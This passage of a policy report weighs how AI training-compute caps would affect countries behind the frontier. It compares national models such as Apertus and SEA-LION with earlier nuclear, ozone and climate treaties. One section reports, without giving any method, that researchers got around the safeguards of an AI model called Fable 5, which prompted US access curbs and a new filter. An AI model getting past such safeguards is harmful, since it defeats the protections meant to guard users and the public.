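A cap of 10²⁷ would forbid none of these models. A country that had just trained a model like the larger Apertus could increase its training compute about 150 times before reaching the cap. The leaders have much less room. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and at that rate the largest runs of 2026 would reach around 2 × 10²⁷. This is only a projection, because the leading developers don't publish their figures. If it is roughly right, the cap would block the leaders' largest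 runs while leaving everyone else room to catch up.

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would still allow every national model in the table. It would constrain countries with the money and chips to exceed it, such as the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and France. Niger would lose only an option it has no realistic prospect of using in the next few years. A complaint on behalf of the whole developing world would therefore be exaggerated, though the middle powers would have a real grievance.

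A training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would seriously affect national projects. Switzerland could keep using Apertus, since the MIRI draft is meant to preserve today's applications, but it could not train the larger model again. It probably couldn't have updated that model either. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the team made the new version by training the old models further, which took about 1.5 million chip-hours for the larger one. If the chips worked as efficiently as before, that was about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well over the 10²³ limit on further training and also over the main cap. A treaty would have to define how such updates count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether a threshold should include any computing after the main training run.

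Most adaptation of existing models would still be allowed even under the MIRI draft, which limits it to 10²³ FLOP. AI Singapore's 8-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION took only about 10²² FLOP. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the limit allows about 240 billion extra tokens of training. A project like Latam-GPT, which a Chilean-led group built on a Llama model of that size, would therefore have to monitor how many tokens it used.

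The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 30 per cent of their peak speed, they could repeat the SEA-LION adaptation in just over three weeks but would need nearly five years to train the small Apertus. So a university in Accra could adapt models without monitoring, but it could not realistically train one from scratch.

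The most important loss from a low cap may be the supply of new open models. AI Singapore builds on models such as Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters and which Google trained on 14 trillion tokens, using about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could train a successor of that size. Programmes that adapt open models could keep the ones they have already downloaded, but they would have to go on using the present generation or switch to smaller models.

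### How better algorithms change a fixed cap

A cap limits the operations used in training, but a model's danger and usefulness depend on what it can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP t years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP today. In less than two years, a model trained just within the cap would match the current larger Apertus model, and after three years, such a run would match one that now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

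Better algorithms would help countries that are behind train more capable models under a fixed cap, but they would also defeat the cap's purpose. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap to a third of its level each year, reaching about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. Training EngGPT2, a model that cost about half a million euros, would then be illegal. The MIRI team proposes restricting research on better algorithms as well. Countries behind the frontier would then get neither a higher cap nor much help from algorithmic progress under the existing one.

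A falling cap would also reach much smaller computing centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips or more but may miss smaller ones. The larger Apertus run never used more than 4,096 chips, so a state that wanted to verify a cap low enough to cover such a run would need inspectors inside ordinary national laboratories.

The threefold figure is an average, and progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues mention that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven by itself. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that a large part of the measured progress appears only in very large models. If they are right, a small national laboratory will benefit less from better algorithms than the average suggests.

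### What a country learns by building

South Korea is the usual example of a country that learned advanced technology by making it. *Imitation to Innovation* (1997), by the Korean management scholar Linsu Kim, describes how its companies did this. Hyundai began by assembling Ford cars in the late 1960s. For the Pony, the first model of its own, it bought the styling in Italy and the engine technology from Mitsubishi, and it didn't produce an engine of its own design until 1991. Samsung entered the market for advanced memory chips in 1983 with a design licensed from Micron, an American company, and led the world market about ten years later.

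Kim concluded that the firms learned because they already had trained engineers and because managers pushed them through one difficult project after another. The firms were well behind the leaders for most of this time. Their experience is good evidence that adapting models and training modest ones is valuable, and it suggests that a country can learn a great deal under a training cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. But both companies depended on foreign designs and machines. Korea would have had a much stronger case against an embargo on these than against a limit on engine size. Similarly, a country today seems to have a much stronger case against being denied chips than against a training cap.

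However, people study South Korea because it succeeded. Brazil also tried to build a computer industry, and from 1984 a law reserved its market for small computers for national firms. The economists Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein found in 1995 that Brazilian machines improved quickly but stayed behind the international standard, so buyers paid more for the same performance. Brazil gave up the policy in the early 1990s. Alice Amsden, who studied Korean industrialisation, thought Korea's government did better than others because it made firms earn their subsidies, above all by exporting. A national AI model that ministries must use regardless of its quality looks more like Brazil's policy than Korea's.

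Catching up in AI is easier than in cars in some ways and harder in others. Keun Lee, a Korean economist, has found that latecomers do best in technologies where knowledge goes out of date quickly, because the leaders' experience then counts for less. This favours latecomers in AI. But a language model may be obsolete within a year, while Hyundai could sell the Pony for several, so a latecomer in AI may have less time to recover its investment.

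*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes what the Swiss team learned by turning a scientific supercomputer into a machine for long training runs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues dealt with faults including a chip driver that slowed the machine unpredictably, an operating system flaw that crashed parts of it, and storage that couldn't keep up. They published their solutions, so an engineer in Nairobi can use them without repeating the work. Most of the experience of finding them stays with the team, which used it to produce a second version about a year later. But Switzerland already had excellent universities and 10,752 suitable Nvidia chips in one public computer, so its success is weak evidence of what Chad would learn from the same attempt.

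### When Washington cut off access

In June 2026 foreign customers saw how quickly they could lose access to an AI service. According to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, on 12 June the Trump administration ordered the American developer Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

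The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter. Business Standard's *US lifts curbs on Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that in over 99 per cent of cases the filter blocks the method Amazon found. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reserved the right to impose the restriction again.

The loss was most visible in India, Anthropic's second-largest market. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reported that the order disrupted developers, security firms and other companies that had started building products on the two models. Neehar Pathare, who runs an Indian cybersecurity company, said banks would go back to older tools and take weeks to fix flaws they could have fixed in hours. Pankit Desai, who runs another, thought losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but called the loss of Mythos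 5 a setback.

People in the security business made these predictions two days after the order, and nobody seems to have measured the actual losses. Fable 5 had been on the market for less than two weeks, so few hospitals or schools can have depended on it. The episode proves that the supplier's government can cut off a service without warning, but not how much harm a long interruption would do.

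The Anthropic curbs are a weaker argument for national models than they first appear. In Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*, Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, argued that countries must be able to shape their own technological destinies. But the article also quotes Paras Chopra, the founder of an Indian research laboratory, who called building a Fable-class model "a compute and funding game", and it reports that India would need tens of billions of dollars to close the gap. A model like Apertus could have kept a translation service running during the weeks of the curbs, but it couldn't have done the work of Mythos 5. An open model that an Indian company had already downloaded could also have kept the service running, because no government can switch off a copy on the user's own computer.

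### What access brings, and what it leaves out

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, concluded in its first report that access to AI tools alone "does not produce equal benefit". The panel found that what was missing was mostly data, skills, working methods and institutions, so its conclusion supports building AI at home less than it may seem to. In India, for example, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved many from blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat them afterwards, and even a better model would have been little use without those clinics.

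Field experiments with foreign models support the same conclusion. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser built on an OpenAI model and found no effect on average. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. Both groups had the same access, so the difference came from what they asked and how they used the advice.

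Results look better when organisations prepare their staff well. Penda Health and OpenAI studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had the AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, after managers worked hard to get them to heed its warnings. But patients did not report a clearly better recovery, and OpenAI, the supplier, took part in the study. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers found that six weeks of after-school lessons with an AI tutor and a teacher raised pupils' test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the additional teaching rather than the AI tutor.

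The panel did argue separately for national capacity. It warned that countries that rely on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI while losing practical control over standards, safeguards and how well the systems fit local needs. It also said that having computing power within their borders increasingly matters for their autonomy. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. The panel thought developing AI may now require coalitions of countries that pool their money, chips, energy and talent.

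McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects that spreading AI quickly, as the UN wants, will make poor countries more dependent on the same few companies. That worry is fair for cloud services but less convincing for open models on local machines. A country that trains its own AI no longer depends on companies that sell AI services, though it still depends on those that sell processors. Even Switzerland trained its national model on American chips.

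### Local languages

The panel reports that AI developers serve only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text. For many countries, these problems are the most practical reason to want a model of their own.

AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch, with 7 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens, using roughly 4 × 10²² FLOP. It then switched to adapting open models from larger developers, and in 2025 it reported that the adapted versions were the best models of their size for Southeast Asian languages. The programme ran many of these tests itself, but its decision to stop training from scratch also suggests that adapting worked better, because it had good reason to be proud of its first model.

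Adapting an existing model to a language works less well when its original training data included almost no text in that language. The makers of Apertus could address this because they chose the training data from the start. They included text in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of the data was in languages other than English. In their own tests, Apertus did better on multilingual tasks than any other model whose data and methods are fully public, and in some cases better than models for which only the parameters are public.

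Model size also helped. Hernández-Cano and colleagues scored both versions on how badly they handled requests involving crime, so lower scores are better. In English the larger model scored 39 and the smaller one 42. In both Hungarian and Malay, the larger scored 40 and the smaller 47. A cap that allowed only the smaller model would therefore hurt speakers of some less common languages more than English speakers, at least on this one measure.

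But Apertus is open, and anyone who speaks one of its 1,811 languages can adapt it. The world needs models with broad language coverage, but not every country needs to train one. In its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, proposes a shared computing facility modelled on CERN. Countries with related languages could use such a facility to train a common model, if the cap allowed it.

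### The costs, and some weak returns

According to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, UNCTAD advises most developing countries to start by adapting existing or open-source models to local conditions, which it calls the "realistic entry point", rather than by building proprietary systems. About 65 per cent of people in the least developed countries are still offline, and an internet connection would do more for them than a national model.

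Training a modest model isn't very expensive. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives the Italian model's total as about 250,000 chip-hours, or €500,000 at €2 an hour. At that rate, the main run of the larger Apertus would have cost about €12 million, though the real cost was probably higher because its chips were newer. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the run used 5 GWh of electricity, about what Kenya's grid supplies in three hours. For a single run of this size, money and skilled people are a bigger obstacle than power.

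The final training run is only part of the cost of a model. The recorded training of Apertus 1.5 took about 2 million chip-hours, but the project was allocated 9 million, which also had to cover experiments, tests and later stages of training. A government then has to pay to run the model for its users and to replace it when it becomes outdated.

Some public and national models have achieved little for the effort put into them. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters trained on a French public supercomputer in 46 natural languages. Within about a year, much smaller models outperformed it. When Sarvam released an adapted model for Indian languages in May 2025, a venture capitalist mocked it for having 23 downloads after two days. Two days is far too short to judge a model, and Sarvam later trained much better ones. Still, a government that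 pays for a model should find out early whether anyone wants to use it.

### Where most of the benefit lies

Most of the measured benefit comes from using and adapting AI in places where clinics, schools and firms have the staff and equipment to act on its output. Training a national model adds some control, a backup if a foreign service disappears, and experience for engineers. There is hardly any evidence that a developing country would gain more by training at the frontier. If the projection for 2026 is roughly right, one of the largest training runs would take about 300 times as much computing as the larger Apertus model.

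This is fairly certain for the next few years and for services such as health care and teaching, but much less certain over decades. Nobody has compared similar countries that did and didn't train their own models, and the panel notes that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. The benefits South Korea got from building took ten or twenty years to appear. A study of Hyundai in 1970 would have missed them, because the company was still assembling other companies' cars.

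On this evidence, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP or higher would currently take little from most countries behind the frontier. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out some national models and, more importantly, the future open models that other countries hope to adapt. Supporters of the lower cap would need to show that models of that size are dangerous enough to justify the loss, or offer the affected countries something in return.

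## How have earlier treaties reconciled development claims with shared dangers?

When governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases, they offered countries something in return for restraint. Each time, poorer countries argued that the limits must not hold back their development. The results have ranged from near-complete success to a war.

### The nuclear bargain

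The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its 191 parties into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All the others promise in article II never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under article III, they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material from their civilian programmes doesn't go into bombs. The five nuclear-weapon states promise in article I not to help anyone else get the weapons, and all parties promise in article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

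In exchange, the countries without nuclear weapons got article IV, under which nothing in the treaty affects any party's "inalienable right" to peaceful "research, production and use of nuclear energy". Parties may exercise this right without discrimination, but they must comply with articles I and II. They also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. China's diplomats later borrowed this language for their peaceful-uses resolutions.

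Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, which doesn't cover a reactor programme that serves a bomb. The article doesn't mention inspections, but when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they declared that countries must also exercise the right in conformity with article III. That article requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, which the agency must carry out in a way that avoids hampering the parties' economic or technological development.

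Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises this right but doesn't grant it, because states already had it as part of their sovereignty. He worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, so he isn't neutral, but the negotiating record he describes is helpful. Several countries proposed amendments specifying rights to particular technologies and duties to supply fuel, and the negotiators adopted none of them. The United States also made clear that the treaty's phrase "fullest possible exchange" would not override its export laws or compel anyone to sell. Article IV thus protects states' freedom to build nuclear power, but it is almost as vague as the Declaration on the Right to Development about what help they can claim.

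### Does the right include enrichment?

The most bitter dispute about article IV is over enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope U-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a weapon needs about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both. Enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with its own civilian enrichment industry is much closer to a bomb than one that buys its fuel.

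Iran told the treaty's 2026 review conference that states have an "inherent right to develop a full national nuclear fuel cycle", including enrichment. It relies on the broad word "production" in article IV and on the article's lack of any distinction between sensitive and other technologies. *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, argues from policy space, basing the claim on each state's sovereign right to define its energy and fuel-cycle policies. Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, argues from capability. According to The Korea Times' *Iran will not abandon uranium enrichment or hand over its uranium* (2026), he asked how a country can claim to have a nuclear industry without "the starting point of the process".

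American officials deny that any country has a right to enrich. One of them argued in November 2013 that article IV is silent on the matter and "neither confers a right nor denies a right", according to Daily Alert's *U.S. Official* (2013), a summary of the briefing. Belyea (2013), in *Stalled Iran Nuclear Talks Highlight Divergent Interpretation*, sets out two further arguments open to Washington:

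- Article IV only stops the treaty itself from affecting the right. The UN Charter overrides other treaties, so action under the Charter could still limit enrichment.
- A state that pursues weapons in breach of article II doesn't meet the condition attached to the right and so can't claim it.

The argument from the Charter is strong in Iran's case because the Security Council ordered Iran in 2006 to suspend enrichment, in a resolution that bound all UN members. Belyea instead suggests that agreement among the Council's five permanent members in the talks could count as UN action, but a shared negotiating position isn't a decision of the Council.

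Goodman's own reading is more generous to Iran than the 2013 briefing's. During the negotiations of the 1960s, American diplomats told other governments that the treaty didn't prohibit enrichment under inspection, and the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. On this view, countries may enrich uranium as long as they don't use it for weapons or hide it from inspectors. The IAEA confirmed in 2003 that Iran had hidden some of its work, and the agency's board later found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. IDSA's *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?*, from an Indian defence institute, also finds that the treaty neither recognises nor prohibits enrichment, and concludes that Iran's interpretation is perhaps not legally incorrect.

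The two governments are partly arguing about the word "right". If enrichment is only permitted, Iran may run centrifuges under inspection, but it can't complain when others refuse to sell it parts or press it to stop. Iran wants a right that others must respect. Its ambassador Gholamhossein Darzi told the General Assembly in October 2026 that no state can unilaterally rewrite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Mehr News Agency's *No single nation can unilaterally rewrite NPT*. That is true, but it also means Iran can't add guarantees that the negotiators left out.

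Washington has also applied its view unevenly. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium, and some American officials wanted the same promise from every later partner. Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam refused. Carnegie Endowment (2013), which noted these refusals, argued that the Emirates' promise would have mattered little if there were plainly no right to enrich. The promise's importance shows how much governments value the option, but it does not prove that a right exists, because a country can also give up a freedom. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025) defend the restrictive view in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, and Sokolski praised the Trump administration for opposing enrichment in Iran. But he also asked whether the administration would help Saudi Arabia enrich, as the US energy secretary had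 suggested.

For a few years, diplomats avoided the question of whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium. Under an interim agreement in November 2013, the two sides planned for Iran to keep an enrichment programme based on its "practical needs". Arms Control Association's *Myths and Misconceptions* (2014) stresses that accepting a programme is not the same as recognising a right. In the final deal of 2015, Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

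Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. By November, Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would not resume enrichment at all, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the war did not destroy the programme, and that the IAEA was still asking for access to Iran's enriched uranium and for the design of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. Its chair called a clause forbidding Iran ever to seek nuclear weapons "a very important reason" for the failure, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*.

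The vague wording of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed almost every country to sign it, which was valuable, but left the hardest case unresolved. The numerical limit in the 2015 nuclear deal restrained Iran more than decades of argument about the word "inalienable" had.

### Why few countries wanted a fuel bank

A fuel bank is a reserve of enriched uranium for countries whose normal supplier cuts them off. It offers them fuel instead of the ability to make it, much like the hypothetical offer of free AI to Ghana. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable access to fuel for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel). Goodman recalls that some governments suspected the proposal was an attempt to deprive them of a right.

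The IAEA then set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with easier terms. It has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium since 2019, about enough to fill one large power reactor. Donors gave some $150 million for it, including $50 million from an American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A country can buy from the bank at the market price if it has lost its supply for political reasons and has kept to its inspection agreement. The country doesn't have to renounce enrichment. Russia keeps a similar reserve of 120 tonnes. No country is known to have bought fuel from either.

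Little use of the fuel reserves doesn't by itself prove that they failed, because they are a backup for supply disruptions, and most buyers have had no trouble getting enriched uranium from the several companies that sell it. But it is hard to name a country that gave up enrichment because of these reserves. The United Arab Emirates, for example, promised not to enrich uranium ten years before the IAEA's fuel bank held any.

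Fuel banks also have limits. They supply uranium but not finished fuel rods, which a factory has to make to fit each type of reactor, so a country with a guaranteed supply of uranium could still be unable to run its power station. The countries most worried about a cut-off are also the least likely to trust foreigners to prevent one. Iran invested in Eurodif, a French enrichment plant, in the 1970s, but received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Some governments also want enrichment for the expertise, the prestige or the option of a weapon, which a fuel bank can't provide.

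The wider treaty has done better. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, partly because of American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb. Civilian use has also spread. According to Goodman, six countries had nuclear power in 1968 and more than 30 have it now, while the IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million to $156 million in 2024. He estimates that this spending grew by about 50 per cent after adjusting for prices, population and membership. He finds little evidence that export controls have deprived developing countries of peaceful technology, though those countries may be less willing to report such problems to a former American official.

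The nuclear precedent does not carry over to AI because inspectors can weigh and track uranium, while someone who steals a trained model can copy it in minutes.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) also give parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes, and both require governments to avoid hampering economic or technological development. The chemical convention further bars parties from keeping trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations. Developing countries have complained for decades that the Australia Group's export lists break these promises. The group's members reply that the lists help them keep their promise not to assist weapons makers.

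The chemical and biological weapons conventions ban the weapons for everyone, including the great powers, so no country can complain that they create two classes of state. They differ mainly in enforcement. Inspectors under the chemical convention visit factories, and they have watched countries destroy all their declared stockpiles. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023. The biological convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft protocol.

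The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention are poor models for a limit on AI training because no economy needs nerve gas or weaponised anthrax, whereas limiting training would also deprive people of the civilian uses of a frontier model.

### How the ozone treaty treated poorer countries

In the 1980s most refrigerators and air conditioners contained chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries used most of the CFCs. But a refrigerator is one of the first things a family buys when it can afford to, so a ban threatened to make development more expensive just as millions of Chinese and Indian households were about to get refrigerators.

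The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made allowance for development in *Article 5*, "Special situation of developing countries" (UNEP). A developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed substances per person a year, at a time when Americans were using more than a kilogram each. It could then delay compliance for ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs", provided it did not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person in the meantime.

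The original wording, which UNEP also publishes, contained the delay and the cap, but the 1987 treaty had no fund to pay for the change. India and China stayed out, which alarmed other countries because the two had no cap on their consumption outside the treaty. Even if they had joined, their combined population of about 1.9 billion could have used 0.3 kg per person, or about 570,000 tonnes a year, around half of what the whole world used in 1986.

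In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into it, and it covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs it. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

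The amended article 5 also gives poorer countries some leverage. It recognises that their ability to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology transfer. A country that has taken all practicable steps but can't meet a limit because this help was inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties must consider the matter at their next meeting, and until then they can't start non-compliance proceedings against it. Poorer countries still can't force anyone to pay, but this protection is more practical than anything in the Declaration on the Right to Development.

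The Montreal Protocol limits the extra time it gives developing countries. Rich countries stopped using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, while developing countries froze their consumption in 1999, halved it by 2005 and stopped in 2010. For HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs, developing countries had to keep consumption at least 10 per cent below their 2009–2010 average from 2015, 35 per cent below it from 2020 and 67.5 per cent below it from 2025. They must stop in 2030, with a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing old machines.

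Limits on HFCs, which warm the climate but don't harm ozone, follow a similar pattern. Under the *Kigali Amendment* (UK government, 2024), added to the protocol in 2016, limits for rich countries began in 2019. Most developing countries froze their consumption in 2024 and must cut it to 20 per cent of their baseline by 2045. A second group, which includes India and several hot oil-producing countries, starts in 2028 and must reach 15 per cent by 2047. The final percentages are nearly the same for all countries, although the baselines differ.

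The Montreal Protocol rewarded countries that joined and also penalized those that didn't. Article 4 restricted members' trade with them in the controlled substances, so they risked losing both supplies and customers.

Every UN member has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and together they have ended about 99 per cent of their use of ozone-depleting substances. The protocol's Multilateral Fund has spent more than $4 billion, a small sum compared with what countries spend on most environmental problems. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies continue.

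In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. China's government closed illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The episode is good evidence for the treaty because air samples revealed cheating that official reports had missed.

Technology transfer was weaker than funding. Jayashree Watal, an Indian trade specialist, reported that when an Indian company tried to license a patented substitute, the supplier asked for $25 million, or else for control of a joint venture or limits on exports. The company thought the price far too high and eventually developed its own process. So the Fund could pay to convert a factory, but it couldn't make a patent owner sell cheaply. AI developers would be in the same position as that patent owner.

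The ozone precedent does not apply to AI because a refrigerator with a substitute chemical keeps food just as cold, while a training cap would withhold the capability that a country wants from a frontier model.

### Climate: from exemption to national pledges

The claim to development has had a bigger role in climate negotiations than anywhere else. When governments wrote the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, developing countries wanted the text to include a right to development, and the United States refused. They compromised on article 3(4), which says that the parties "have a right to, and should, promote sustainable development". The convention's main principle is that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and that developed countries should take the lead. Like the ozone treaty, the convention makes poorer countries' fulfilment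 of their commitments depend on finance and technology from richer ones. This condition is in article 4(7), which also recognises development and the end of poverty as poorer countries' "first and overriding priorities".

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, negotiators turned this principle into an exemption. Industrialised countries accepted binding targets that together would have cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets, and the protocol set no end date for the exemption and no threshold at which a country would lose it. The list of countries with targets largely repeated the 1992 list of rich and formerly communist states. Singapore and Qatar therefore had no targets, though Qatar soon had some of the highest emissions per person in the world.

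The US Senate had already resolved by 95 votes to 0 that it wouldn't accept a treaty without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew. The industrialised countries that stayed met their first targets, some of them by buying credits for cuts elsewhere. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012, with much of the growth in China. China was still a poor country in 1997 and might well have refused any target, so it would be unfair to blame the exemption alone. But the exemption didn't specify when developing countries would have to accept limits, which gave the United States an excuse to stay out and fast-growing countries no reason to prepare.

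Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country must submit a climate plan and update it every five years, but each chooses its own target. Developed countries should still take the lead with absolute cuts in emissions, and other countries are supposed to move towards such cuts over time. The preamble refers to the right to development alongside other human rights. Almost all states joined, though the United States left for a second time in January 2026.

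The pledges have reduced expected warming, but not enough. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5 °C this century if countries carried out their plans, against a goal of well below 2 °C. Rich countries had promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but they first reached that amount in 2022, and much of it was loans. Poorer governments have good reason to remember this if someone promises them future payments in return for restraint now.

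### Subsistence, luxury and the cost of restraint

Philosophers have asked what a development claim should cover when everyone shares a danger. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the American philosopher Henry Shue distinguished emissions people need for subsistence from those that are luxuries. A family that grows rice or keeps a few cattle releases methane so that it can eat, while someone who drives a large car for fun releases carbon dioxide but could stop without serious harm. Shue argued that it is unfair to ask the family to cut its emissions so that the driver can keep his, even if that is the cheapest way to reach a global target.

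Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions is persuasive at the extremes but hard to apply to cases in between. A cement works in Ethiopia isn't subsistence in the way a rice field is, but Ethiopians can't build clinics without cement. Shue also came to stress that poor people need energy, not emissions, so they have a claim to emit only while they have no affordable alternative. If someone provides clean electricity at the same price, that claim disappears, and the remaining question is who pays for the power.

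In *The Moral Challenge of Dangerous Climate Change* (2014), the political philosopher Darrel Moellendorf develops article 3(4) of the climate convention into a right to sustainable development. He argues that no climate agreement may impose costs on poor countries that would prolong poverty if another arrangement could avoid it. He would divide the costs mainly according to countries' ability to pay.

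Moellendorf's right is more useful than Shue's distinction for emissions that are neither clearly subsistence nor clearly luxury, such as those from cement, because it doesn't require classifying them. It is also compatible with very strict limits, since a poor country can't use it to insist on burning coal if rich countries pay for the alternative. The right doesn't help much when there is no alternative to buy, or when a government objects to being dependent rather than to the cost.

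Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict turned a similar idea into numbers in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (2008). They set a development threshold of $7,500 a year per person, adjusted for local prices, which is a little above what they considered a global poverty line. People below the threshold owe nothing. A country's capacity is the total of all income above it:

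capacity = sum of (income − $7,500), for everyone who earns more than $7,500

Its responsibility is its total emissions since 1990, apart from those that come from consumption below the threshold. The country's share of the global effort is the average of its shares of the two:

share of effort = ½ × share of world capacity + ½ × share of world responsibility

In the framework's figures for 2010, India's average income was about $2,800, well below the threshold, so a formula based on national averages would have exempted its millionaires along with everyone else. The framework instead counts the minority of people above the threshold. India had 0.7 per cent of the world's capacity and 0.3 per cent of its responsibility, and weighting the two equally gives it a 0.5 per cent share of the global obligation (½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3). If the world had to cut emissions 10 billion tonnes below their expected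 level, India would have to pay for 50 million tonnes of the cut. If the cut were divided by population, India would have to pay for 1.7 billion tonnes.

The American share of the cuts was about 33 per cent, or 3.3 billion tonnes, which was more than half of what the country emitted. The United States would have had to pay for many of these cuts abroad. India's share would rise to about 2.3 per cent by 2030 as more Indians passed the threshold.

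The framework has two advantages over Kyoto's list. It protects poor people rather than the governments that speak for them, which is closer to the Declaration, and countries take on more as they grow richer, without renegotiation. But the results depend heavily on the threshold and on the starting year of 1990. An earlier year would have given Britain and the United States larger obligations. No government has adopted the formula, probably because rich ones would have to pay more than their voters would accept.

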